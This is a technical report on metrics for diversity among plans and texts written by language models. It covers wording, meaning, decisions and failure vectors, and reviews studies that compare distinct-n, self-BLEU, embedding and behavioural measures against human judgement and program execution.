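# Measuring diversity in generated plans: wording, meaning, decisions and failures

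## Four ways in which two plans can differ

Diversity metrics for generated plans measure how much several plans for the same task differ. Each candidate plan is written by a proposer, which is a language model or a model with a particular prompt. Two candidates can differ in their wording, their meaning, the decisions they commit someone to, and the conditions under which they fail. Researchers in text generation, automated planning, machine learning and software reliability have each built metrics for the kind of difference they cared about, and two such metrics can rank the same pairs of plans in opposite orders.

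Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, describes an "open agency" in which generative models write diverse plans, separate critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen steps. Such a system is safer than a single planner only if it produces a sound plan when another is flawed. If every proposer overlooks the same thing, all the plans share the same mistake, and an extra proposer adds what *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) calls "nominal redundancy".

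In N-version programming, an older idea from software engineering, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. Its advocates assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that, under this assumption, the system's failure probability falls roughly as the Nth power of a single version's. Similarly, if two plans each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred. If they always fail together, both will fail one time in ten, and the second plan adds no protection.

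### Wording and meaning

Lexical diversity is difference in the words and word sequences of the candidates. The usual measure, distinct-n, comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted to show that their chatbot gave fewer stock replies. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, define it as follows:

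distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences in the set) ÷ (total number of n-word sequences in the set)

The sequences are single words when n = 1 and pairs of neighbouring words when n = 2. A value of 1 means that no sequence occurs twice. Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words instead, which gives a slightly lower figure for word pairs because a nine-word sentence contains only eight pairs. Anyone comparing published values has to check which denominator was used.

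This report uses an invented example from here on. An office is moving its staff from an old records system to a new one, and three proposers each submit one plan.

- Plan A: "Copy the database tonight, then switch all users tomorrow."
- Plan B: "This evening duplicate every record; move everyone over the following day."
- Plan C: "Copy the database tonight, then switch ten users tomorrow."

Plan A contains 8 word pairs and plan B contains 10, with none in common, so distinct-2 for A and B is 18/18 = 1.0, the highest possible value. Plan C also contains 8 word pairs, 6 of which occur in A, so distinct-2 for A and C is 10/16 = 0.625. (With the denominator used by Li and colleagues, the values are 18/20 = 0.90 and 10/18 = 0.56.) By this measure, A and B are much more diverse than A and C, even though B says the same thing as A in other words.

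Semantic diversity is difference in meaning between candidates. Li and colleagues found that a step they added to make replies differ from one another raised lexical diversity but left semantic diversity unchanged, because it produced pairs like "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

Researchers estimate semantic diversity either by asking a judge, human or model, or by computing with embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to a text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a similarity score: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle. Tevet and Berant give a general recipe for turning any such score into a diversity metric, which is to average it over all pairs in the set and flip the sign. Adding 1 makes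 the scale start at zero and changes no ranking. The result is embedding dispersion. For k candidates with embedding vectors e₁ to eₖ,

dispersion = 1 − [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

For two plans, this is one minus their cosine similarity. Tieman and Markou apply the same idea to whole models. They average the cosine similarity between one model's responses and another's on the same prompt, average again over prompts, and subtract the result from 1. This version suits someone who has to choose proposers before any plans exist, because it describes the pair of models rather than one batch of text.

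The dispersion of the three office plans depends on the encoder, so the example has no single correct value. A good encoder should place A close to B, but it will probably also place A close to C, which has the same topic and eight of the same nine words. A comparison with human judgement can test whether real encoders keep pairs like A and C apart.

### Decisions

Replacing "all" with "ten" changes the text only slightly but greatly changes what happens to the office. Decision-level diversity is how much plans differ in the choices they commit to: their actions, the order and scale of those actions, and what the actions depend on. Comparing plans at this level requires first reducing each one to its choices.

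| Choice | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to copy the records | tonight | tonight | tonight |
| When to switch users | tomorrow | tomorrow | tomorrow |
| How many users to switch | all | all | ten |
| System that most staff depend on afterwards | new | new | old |

A and B agree in every row. C parts from them on scale, and the last row follows from that.

None of the three plans explicitly includes the information in the last row, so a reader has to infer it, and it is debatable whether it counts as a choice. A and C differ in one row of three if it is excluded and in two of four if it is included. Any decision-level metric depends in this way on which choices someone chose to record, so it takes more work than counting words and is easier to dispute.

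Programs have no exact counterpart to this level. The closest is the part of code similarity that goes beyond matching tokens. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measure what they call structural diversity with a score weighted 20 per cent on word sequences and 80 per cent on the program's syntax tree and data flow. They measure this separately from behavioural diversity, which concerns the tests that a program fails.

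### Failure vectors

The outcome level needs two things that the text of a plan does not supply: a criterion of success and a fixed list of conditions to try the plan against. For the office, a plan succeeds if most staff can work with intact records two days later. The scenarios are these:

1. The source database is already corrupt.
2. The new system crashes under full load.
3. Logins to the new system fail.
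4. An administrator shuts off the old system early.
5. A server restarts briefly.
6. One user forgets a password.

A corrupt source makes every plan fail, since all three copy from it and the old system runs on it. A crash under full load or a login failure stops A and B, because they have moved everyone to the new system. C has moved only ten people, which is too few to cause the crash, and if those ten cannot log in, most of the office can keep working. An early shutdown of the old system doesn't affect A and B, because nobody uses it any more, but it leaves most staff under C without a working system. The last two scenarios are inconvenient but don't make any plan fail.

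Each plan has a failure vector, with 1 for each failure and 0 for each pass. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* for a program's pass-or-fail record over a whole test suite.

| Scenario | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source corrupt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Crash under full load | 1 | 1 | 0 |
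| 3. Logins fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Old system off early | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Brief restart | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Forgotten password | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting the scenarios by joint outcome gives a two-by-two table for each pair of plans, here side by side:

| | B fails | B passes | C fails | C passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A passes | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The pairwise statistics of the ensemble literature, such as disagreement, double-fault and Q, are all arithmetic on four counts of this sort.

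Almeida and colleagues study a "1-out-of-2 system", which fails only if both of its programs fail on the same test. By that rule, A paired with B fails in three of the six scenarios, the same as A alone, and A paired with C fails in one. However, a computer can run two programs on the same input, but an office migrates only once, so A and C can fail as rarely as one time in six only if a critic picks the plan that will survive whenever there is one.

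A failure vector also covers only a sample of the situations a plan could meet. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) define a program's failure set as the part it handles wrongly out of every demand it could ever meet. Six scenarios are a tiny fraction of the demands a plan could face. A seventh might even separate A from B, because a literal-minded technician who duplicates "every record" could leave behind the access settings that a copy of the database would have included.

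The success criterion matters just as much. If it required every member of staff, rather than most, to be able to work, C would also fail scenario 3 and all three plans would fail scenario 6. The co-failures of A and C (the scenarios on which both fail) would then rise from one to three, even though the plans themselves were unchanged.

### The independence baseline

Two plans that fail often will overlap often, whatever their authors have in common, so a raw count of co-failures mixes up weakness with likeness. The remedy is to ask how much overlap chance alone would produce if each plan kept its own number of failures. Nogueira and colleagues compute it as

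expected co-failures = Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

where Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the numbers of tests that the two candidates fail and T is the number of tests. The reasoning is short. Hold one candidate's failures where they are and scatter the other's at random over the tests; each scattered failure lands on one of the fixed ones with probability Fᵢ/T, and there are Fⱼ of them.

For A and B, the baseline is 3 × 3 / 6 = 1.5 and the observed number is 3, so they fail together twice as often as unrelated plans with the same failure rates would. For A and C, the baseline is 3 × 2 / 6 = 1, which equals the observed number. A and C therefore fail independently, but they are not complementary, because complementary plans would fail together less often than the baseline.

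Nogueira and colleagues then divide the gap between the observed and expected numbers of shared failures by its standard deviation, the square root of FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)). The result is about 2.2 for A with B and 0 for A with C. With six scenarios, even the larger value is weak evidence. There are 20 ways to place three failures among six scenarios, so two unrelated plans with three failures each would fail in the same three scenarios one time in twenty.

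A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every test is equally likely to defeat a plan. That is false here, since scenario 1 defeats any plan that copies the database and scenarios 5 and 6 defeat none. Dropping scenarios 5 and 6 reduces T to 4 and raises the baseline for A with C to 1.5, so the single observed co-failure makes the pair look complementary. Adding six more such scenarios to the original list lowers the baseline to 0.5, which makes the same pair look correlated. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and partly address it by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, though difficulty still varies within each group.

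Uneven difficulty also helps explain why separate authors fail together. Knight and Leveson suspected before their experiment that people solving a hard problem make the same mistakes even when they work alone, for instance at boundary conditions. In a theoretical model from the 1980s that Almeida and colleagues adopt, developers who have no contact with each other still write programs that fail together if they all find the same cases hard. Co-failure above the baseline can therefore come from habits that the proposers share or from scenarios in which almost anyone's plan would fail. Both are equally bad for the office, but changing the proposers helps only with shared habits.

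### Different inputs, different wrong results, different causes

"Failing differently" has three meanings in this literature, and authors do not always distinguish them. The discussion so far has used the simplest meaning, which is failing on different inputs. For example, if the new system crashes, A fails and C does not.

Two candidates can also fail on the same input but produce different wrong results. This difference is important when a voter or comparator checks their outputs. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which runs two programs side by side and disconnects if their outputs differ too much. Different errors trigger the disconnection, and the crew has backup procedures, but identical errors go undetected. Knight and Leveson therefore define a common-mode failure as identical incorrect output on the same input. However, their experiment recorded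 a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference version, so its joint failures include every case where programs failed on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs matched.

For exam questions, the corresponding measure is same-wrong-answer agreement. Tieman and Markou take all pairs of answers from two models in which at least one is wrong, and compute the share in which both models give the identical wrong answer. They correct for chance by using other models' errors to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. Wrong results are seldom so easy to match in plans. In scenario 1, A leaves the whole office in the new system with corrupt records, and C leaves ten people there and everyone else in the old system with the same corrupt records. It is hard to say whether those are one wrong result or two, and no voter is comparing them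 anyway, so this sense of the phrase matters less for plans than for exam answers.

Whether two plans fail from different causes is the hardest difference to establish. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs by hand to find out why they failed. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, most of the 34 partly correct programs failed for the same reason. They relied on totals such as the dimensions of the grid and ignored how the values were laid out. Yet the 34 programs showed 16 distinct failure patterns. Unrelated faults can also produce identical passes and fails.

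Littlewood and colleagues define a fault as the set of failing demands that one successful repair turns into successes, which avoids guessing at anyone's reasoning. Adding the sentence "Keep the old system open and up to date for everyone for a week" to plan A repairs both scenarios 2 and 3, so on this definition they were one fault. Plan C fails in scenario 4 because most staff have no way into the new system. Opening both systems to everyone would fix all three failures. The failures of A and C overlap only in the corrupt source, but neither plan gives the staff another system to use if their one system is down. Littlewood and colleagues warn that we cannot infer anything about a designer's mistake from a set of repaired demands. How broadly to describe a cause remains a judgement, and a reviewer who describes it broadly enough can make almost any two failures look related.

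### Prediction before the failures are known

Someone assembling proposers needs to know in advance which of them are likely to fail together. A diversity metric should therefore be tested on whether its value, computed before anyone has seen the failures, predicts them. Distinct-n, embedding dispersion and a comparison of decisions can all be tested this way because they need only the text of the plans. A statistic computed from failure vectors can be tested only if it is computed on one set of scenarios and used to predict failures on another, since on the same scenarios it only describes failures that have already happened.

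Tieman and Markou measured the distances between 38 language models using their responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They then looked for shared errors on ten families of benchmark questions that they had not used to calculate the distances. They also held the models' accuracy fixed. Without that control, a metric can appear to predict shared failures when it only reflects skill, since two strong models rarely fail together however alike they are.

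Distinct-2 ranks the pairs of office plans in the wrong order. It gives its maximum score to A and B, which fail in exactly the same scenarios, and a much lower score to A and C, which share one failure. The table of decisions ranks the pairs correctly. This is weak evidence about either metric, because the plans were written so that differences in wording would not match differences in outcome. With real proposers, a change of wording may well accompany a change of decision. Finding out how closely the two are linked requires measurements over many pairs of real candidates, compared with the overlap in failures expected from their individual failure rates alone.

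## Text diversity metrics tested against human judgement

A diversity metric gives a number for any set of texts, even if it misses the kind of difference its user cares about. Tevet and Berant ran the first systematic test of these metrics in 2020, when each paper on text generation used whichever metric its authors preferred and the field had no agreed way to check one. They produced sets of texts with deliberately high or low diversity, then checked whether a metric ranked the sets in the right order.

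In their framework, a "tester", either a language model or a person, receives a context such as the opening of a story and writes several responses to it. A setting called the diversity parameter controls how varied the responses should be. The metric scores each set of responses without access to this setting. The framework then grades the metric by Spearman's rank correlation between its scores and the settings, which is 1 if the two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The contexts came from three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing three words taken from a film script.

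Tevet and Berant compared five automatic metrics with the judgements of ten crowd workers, who rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5. Two of the metrics use word sequences. One is distinct-n, averaged over sequences of one to five words, and the other is the cosine similarity between counts of those sequences. The remaining three use BERT, a neural language model from 2018, or a close relative of it. BERT-STS predicts how similar people would judge two sentences to be. BERTScore matches two texts word by word through embeddings. Sentence-BERT gives each text a single embedding, so its score is the embedding dispersion defined earlier.

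### Temperature and content

In the decoding test, the tester is a language model and the diversity parameter is its sampling temperature. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature makes it more likely to pick an improbable word. The researchers varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 and collected ten responses per set.

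For the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to a context, making them as different in content and structure as they could. Each worker then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, changing the wording but keeping the meaning. For each task, this produced 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low content diversity, all varied in wording.

| Spearman correlation | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: prompts | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: prompts |
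|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Word-sequence cosine | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| BERT-STS | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human rating | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n follows temperature closely because temperature affects which words a model chooses, and distinct-n counts the different word sequences that result. At a temperature of 0.25, a model completing a story about a fire next door repeatedly wrote "It was a fire". At 1.1 it wrote novel sentences, some of them gibberish. Garbled sentences raise the count by adding new word sequences, but a human reader finds little new in them. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes a text's form rather than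 its content. Raising the temperature to get more varied plans will therefore improve the distinct-n score whether or not the plans change in substance.

In the content test, the order of the metrics nearly reverses. The correlations look low partly because a score with few ties cannot correlate above about 0.87 with a setting that has only two values, so the human ratings' correlation of 0.85 on stories is close to the maximum. With the best possible cut-off for each metric, distinct-n sorted 67 to 77 per cent of the sets correctly, Sentence-BERT 79 to 90 per cent and the human ratings 81 to 95 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

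People probably did better partly because they had read the context, while the automatic metrics scored only the responses. One context was a question about what the speaker had missed in the first 20 minutes. "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" have no words in common, but anyone who has read the question knows that they are the same answer. The human score also averages ten opinions. People beat every automatic metric throughout, but by very different margins, and their lead over Sentence-BERT on replies was small (81 against 79 per cent).

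Human ratings also have weaknesses. In pilot experiments, people gave a varied set a lower diversity score if its responses were bad, so the researchers had to tell the crowd workers to ignore quality. Asking workers to rate the similarity of each pair of responses and averaging the ratings cost three times as much as asking about the whole set, and the averages tracked temperature less well.

Tevet and Berant also collected 6,000 sets by the content-test method, 2,000 for each task, and released them as a benchmark called McDiv. Distinct-n does moderately well on it, with correlations of about 0.5, because people who write different content almost always use different words. To remove this advantage, the researchers sorted the sets by distinct-n, divided the list into groups of 40 and drew equal numbers of sets with high and low content diversity from each group. On the resulting 3,000 sets,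 distinct-n has a correlation of zero by construction, while Sentence-BERT has correlations of 0.53 to 0.73. On a random 200 of these sets per task, the correlations were 0.70 to 0.84 for human ratings and 0.60 to 0.75 for Sentence-BERT.

These results cover only one of the two mistakes a metric can make about the office plans. Plans A and B resemble the rephrased sets, but the content test contains nothing like A and C, which differ by a single word, because every set was designed to have varied wording. A good score on McDiv is therefore not evidence that a metric can tell A from C.

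### Self-BLEU, corrected distinct-n and the Vendi Score

Self-BLEU and the Vendi Score (introduced in 2023) are now common but were not among the five metrics. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested both, along with distinct-n and several others, in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*.

Self-BLEU reuses BLEU, a score that translation researchers designed to compare a machine's output with a human translation. Here it compares the candidates with one another. For k candidates s₁ to sₖ,

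self-BLEU = [1 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ BLEU(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

BLEU(sᵢ, sⱼ) is based on the share of sᵢ's word sequences that also occur in sⱼ. This share is calculated for each sequence length, usually one to four words, and BLEU is the geometric mean of the results, reduced if sᵢ is the shorter text. A score of 1 means the candidates are copies, and 0 means they share no long word sequences. Many papers report one minus this value so that higher means more diverse. Plans A and B score 0 and plans A and C score 0.66, so self-BLEU is wrong in the same way as distinct-2.

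Distinct-n has a further problem, which is length. Dividing by the total number of sequences stops a long text from scoring high merely because it contains more words, but it overcorrects, since the longer a text runs, the more often its words recur. Suppose that a writer draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 equally likely ones. A text of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones, for a distinct-1 of 0.95. With 1,000 words it will contain about 632, and distinct-1 drops to 0.63 even though the writer has not changed. The correction is to divide by the number of different words that chance would produce at that length:

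corrected distinct-1 = D / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

D is the number of different words in the text, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. Any given word is missing from C random draws with probability (1 − 1/V)^C, which gives the expected number of different words in the denominator. A score of 1 means the text has as many different words as random draws of the same length would give. Both texts above now score 1. Real words are far from equally likely and someone has to choose V, so the correction reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. Length matters for plans because one proposer may write half a page and another five pages.

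The Vendi Score starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs of candidates, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by k, the number of candidates, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ add up to 1. Then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi Score is the effective number of different candidates in a set. Five identical plans score 1, and five plans with no similarity score 5. Two plans with a cosine similarity of 0.9 score 1.22. The similarities can come from shared word sequences or from embeddings, so the score can measure form or content.

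### Paraphrases and nonsense

Zhang and colleagues worked with commonsense generation, in which a model receives a few words such as *dog*, *throw*, *frisbee* and *catch* and writes an everyday sentence containing all of them. Three language models each wrote four sentences, A to D, for each group of words. The researchers then replaced some sentences with paraphrases of others, marked here by asterisks, to lower diversity in steps: {A, A\*, B, C}, then {A, A\*, B, B\*}, then {A, A\*, A\*\*, B}. They also made low-quality sets by asking for nonsense, shuffling the nouns within each sentence, or shuffling all the words.

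On the sets written by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU on sequences of up to three words (reported as one minus the score, in per cent) fell from 79.5 for the original sentences to 63.3 for the most heavily paraphrased. Distinct-4 fell only from 93.0 to 89.9. Entropy-2, which measures how evenly word pairs are spread, rose, perhaps because the paraphrased sentences were longer. Chamfer distance, which averages each sentence's distance to its nearest neighbour in embedding space, dropped furthest, from 20.1 to 3.1, on {A, A\*, B, B\*}, where every sentence has a close paraphrase.

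The researchers measured each metric's accuracy as the share of pairs of sets on which it agreed with GPT-4o about which set was more diverse, so 50 per cent is chance. GPT-4o scored each set from 1 to 5, five times. The researchers had first asked it to choose between the two sets, but it picked whichever came second 87 per cent of the time. The figures below are for sets written by GPT-4-turbo. The metrics in the last two rows use embeddings, and the version of the Vendi Score shown gives extra weight to rare kinds of sentence.

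| Accuracy, per cent | High-quality sets | Low-quality sets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 73.5 | 27.6 |
| Vendi Score on word sequences | 73.7 | 28.8 |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| Chamfer distance | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| Vendi Score on embeddings | 80.2 | 81.1 |

Self-BLEU's accuracy of 27.6 per cent is much worse than guessing, because it usually ranked the two sets in the opposite order to GPT-4o. Its accuracy also fell below 40 per cent on low-quality sets from the two other models. Shuffling the words of a sentence breaks up the sequences it shares with other sentences in the set, which makes the set look highly varied. This cannot fully explain the low accuracy, because shuffling also raises Distinct-4 to 99.9, and the accuracy of Distinct-4 did not collapse. Embedding-based metrics had accuracies between about 67 and 89 per cent across all three models and both levels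 of quality.

That steadiness did not hold on every dataset. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the low-quality comparison on ComVE, a dataset in which models explain why a statement makes no sense, the embedding metrics also fell to 38 or 39 per cent, though self-BLEU did worse, at 21 or 22. There is also reason for caution about the GPT-4o ratings used to judge the metrics. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 80.6 per cent of the time, but the annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and the 70 pairs in that check all came from high-quality sets. No human check supports GPT-4o's ratings of the nonsense and shuffled sentences, where the gap between the metrics is widest, and the prompt had told it to consider common sense.

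A proposer can raise the word-based diversity score of a pool of plans by writing badly. A pool that includes one incoherent plan may score higher than a pool of sound alternatives.

### Newer encoders

Sentence-BERT and the encoder used for the 2025 results are old by current standards. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) reused Tevet and Berant's temperature data with five encoders, the newest of them Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It introduced PLDiv, a metric based on the shape of the embedding cloud, and found that with the two Qwen3 encoders PLDiv matched the human ratings better than the rival metrics on all three tasks. A later paper, *PLDiv* (2026), claims consistently good results only for replies and prompts. In both papers, the researchers tested their own metric. They also used texts from the old models in the decoding test, so the results do not show whether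 a newer encoder separates new content from new phrasing.

A broader comparison gives more reason to doubt the usual formula, mean pairwise distance (also called embedding dispersion). In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were. Mean pairwise distance did only about half as well on this text as on simulated data, and several other measures beat it. Graph Entropy, which builds a network over the embeddings, did best. Its average correlation with the true diversity order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all.

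The result also depended on the encoder. With the small MiniLM encoder, mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of topics and their evenness. With Qwen3 it was reasonable at both, and with E5, which is similar in size to Qwen3, it was strong on evenness but weak on number. A newer encoder can therefore help, but it has to be tested on the kind of difference being measured. The benchmark also sorts single sentences by topic, whereas rival plans for one task usually share a topic and run to many sentences.

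### Product ideas that spread out but stay in clusters

A pool of ideas can become more dispersed and still consist of a few groups. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared two pools of ideas for products that college students might buy for under 50 dollars. MBA students had proposed one pool in 2021, and language models generated the other. The study measured the embedding dispersion of each pool.

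The human pool scored 0.773 for dispersion and GPT-4's first pool scored 0.585. Part of that gap might have come from style, since the students wrote in the first person and asked rhetorical questions while GPT-4 wrote uniform product listings. To check, the researchers had another model rewrite every idea in one neutral style. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the gap remained, which is good evidence that dispersion reflected differences between the products themselves and not just in how they were described.

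Mixing ideas from four companies' models raised dispersion to 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the human pool. Giving GPT-4o randomly chosen student personas raised its dispersion from 0.679 to 0.757. Asking GPT-4o for one idea in each of many separate sessions lowered it to 0.452, so repeated independent calls to one model with one prompt are a poor way to get variety.

Terwiesch and colleagues then made the personas stranger in five steps, from near-identical business students to time travellers and a sentient cloud. Dispersion rose from 0.691 for the business students to 0.750 for a varied group of students, then fell to 0.724 for the strangest personas. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the stranger prompts moved the ideas away from the human ones, but the ideas still clustered heavily, in regions where the human students had proposed little. The map is only an illustration,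 because reducing 512 dimensions to two can distort distances and grouping.

Dispersion can miss clusters that matter to someone choosing among plans, because it averages the distances between all pairs. Suppose one pool of ten ideas forms two groups of five, identical within each group and unrelated across groups. Of the 45 pairs, 25 cross between the groups at a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 25/45, or 0.56. A second pool of ten ideas, in which every pair is 0.56 apart, has the same dispersion, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first pool and 6 for the second.

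A large pool can also leave some human ideas without a close match. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a human idea to the nearest machine idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

### Difference that people notice, and failure

The tests so far compare metrics with differences that someone intended or noticed, as captured by an instruction to vary the content, a rating from 1 to 5, or a topic label. Embedding metrics agree with these measures better than word counts do, which is a reason to prefer them for finding plans that say different things. This agreement does not show that such plans fail under different conditions. A reader would rate two office plans as very different if one moved the records to a cloud service and the other to a machine in the basement, yet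 both would fail if they copied the same corrupt database.

Testing a diversity metric against failure requires candidates that someone can run, and these studies have none. A story ending or a sentence about a frisbee has no failure vector, and the buyers who rated the product ideas judged descriptions of products that nobody had built.

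## Wording against executed behaviour in generated programs

Researchers can compare programs by running them and recording what they do, without asking anyone to judge how similar they seem. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, did this for programs written by 19 language models and also scored the programs with metrics based on words and embeddings.

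To create tasks that allow many different answers, the researchers took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the goal of each, leaving a description of the input, an example and the name of the function to write. One task describes the input only as datasets of four real numbers each, so the model has to decide what to compute from them. Each model wrote 32 programs per task, or 3,456 in total, for each of three prompts: one without examples, one with two examples, and one with two examples and step-by-step reasoning.

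### Counting distinct behaviours

All the programs for a task run on the same fixed list of test inputs, usually at least ten. A program is valid if it produces an output for every input without an error. Two valid programs have the same behaviour only if their outputs match on every input. Then

effective semantic diversity = (number of different behaviours among the valid programs) ÷ (number of all programs, valid or not)

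Suppose a task's input is a list of numbers, a model writes six programs, and there are two test inputs.

| Program | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Output for 4, 4 | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add up the list with a built-in function | 6 | 8 | yes |
| 2. Start from the first number and add the others one by one | 6 | 8 | yes |
| 3. Find the largest number | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 4. Count the numbers | 3 | 2 | yes |
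| 5. Return the third number | 2 | error | no |
| 6. Compute a total but never return it | none | none | no |

Programs 1 and 2 share a behaviour despite their different code. Programs 3 and 4 agree on the first input but differ on the second. The four valid programs therefore show three behaviours, and the score is 3/6 = 0.5. Distinct-n would count both the different code in programs 1 and 2 and the two broken programs.

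The score depends on the inputs. With only the first input, programs 3 and 4 would count as duplicates and program 5 would be valid. Shypula and colleagues accept that their tests may miss rare cases in which two programs differ, because missing them understates diversity. The score also ignores how much two outputs differ. The researchers recorded each output's type as well as its value, so programs that return 6 and 6.0 would count as two behaviours.

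Validity here means only that a program runs. No program can be wrong, because the task has no goal. The researchers repeated the experiment with a stricter rule that required the output to be a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers, and the main results held.

### Preference tuning and duplicates

The models belong to the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and differ in how developers trained them after initial training on text. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning trains it towards answers preferred by people or by a model used in their place. Preference tuning includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it generates.

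The table below compares preference-tuned models with models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Differences are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large. Lexical diversity is a length-corrected distinct-n for sequences of four. Syntactic diversity applies the same idea to pieces of a program's syntax tree, after removing the effect of variable names.

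| Effect size (d) | Preference tuning, all programs | Reinforcement learning, all programs | Preference tuning, valid programs | Reinforcement learning, valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.97 | +3.19 | – | – |
| Diversity of behaviour | +0.77 | +2.49 | −1.31 | −3.12 |
| Syntactic diversity | −1.30 | −2.43 | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.83 | −1.20 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
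| Embedding diversity | −1.86 | −2.29 | −1.39 | −2.25 |

In the first two columns, preference-tuned models wrote programs with more similar wording, yet each batch of 32 contained more distinct working behaviours. Someone who chose a model by distinct-n would therefore have picked one that produced fewer of these behaviours.

Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning. DPO alone raised effective semantic diversity by 0.39, which was not statistically significant. The reinforcement learning comparison covers only three models, all from the Tülu 3 family, under three prompts each. Model size had a much smaller effect, with larger models scoring 0.26 higher.

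The last two columns show that preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than the other models did. They still scored higher on diversity overall because many more of their programs ran. For example, suppose two models each write 32 programs. If the first writes 12 valid programs with 9 behaviours and the second writes 24 valid programs with 12 behaviours, the first scores 9/32 and the second 12/32. The second scores higher even though half of its valid programs repeat a behaviour already in the batch, compared with a quarter of the first model's.

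A larger batch from the same model will contain more repeats, so Shypula and colleagues could not use the same formula for this comparison. A model with four equally likely behaviours would score about 0.68 on a batch of 4 valid programs and 0.125 on a batch of 32. The researchers instead used the share of pairs that behave differently, which averages 0.75 for this model at any batch size. In the example with six programs, 5 of the 6 pairs of valid programs behave differently.

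The researchers also give a version of the pairwise score that includes invalid programs, but they define it inconsistently. In the main text, a valid program paired with an invalid one counts as different, but in an appendix the pair adds nothing to the score. The six programs score 13/15 by the first rule and 5/15 by the second. The first rule gives a model a higher score for mixing broken programs with working ones, which is the error the measure was meant to prevent. Neither rule affects the comparison among valid programs.

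### Embeddings and broken programs

The main embedding metric was CodeBERTScore, which compares programs using a neural network trained on code. The base Llama 3.1 model, which had no training after the initial stage, scored as the most diverse of three models compared across temperatures, although very few of its programs were valid. Embeddings from another code model, CodeLlama, gave similar results. Across the whole study, preference tuning lowered embedding diversity by 2.29 relative to base models but raised effective semantic diversity by 1.29. The study also used GPT-4o-mini to judge similarity, but its scores rose with temperature and did not seem to reflect whether the programs worked.

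Zhang and colleagues found that word-based metrics could score nonsense as diverse, while embedding metrics mostly did not. In code, embedding metrics had the same problem. A broken program can be far from every other program in embedding space, which raises a diversity score that averages distances between pairs.

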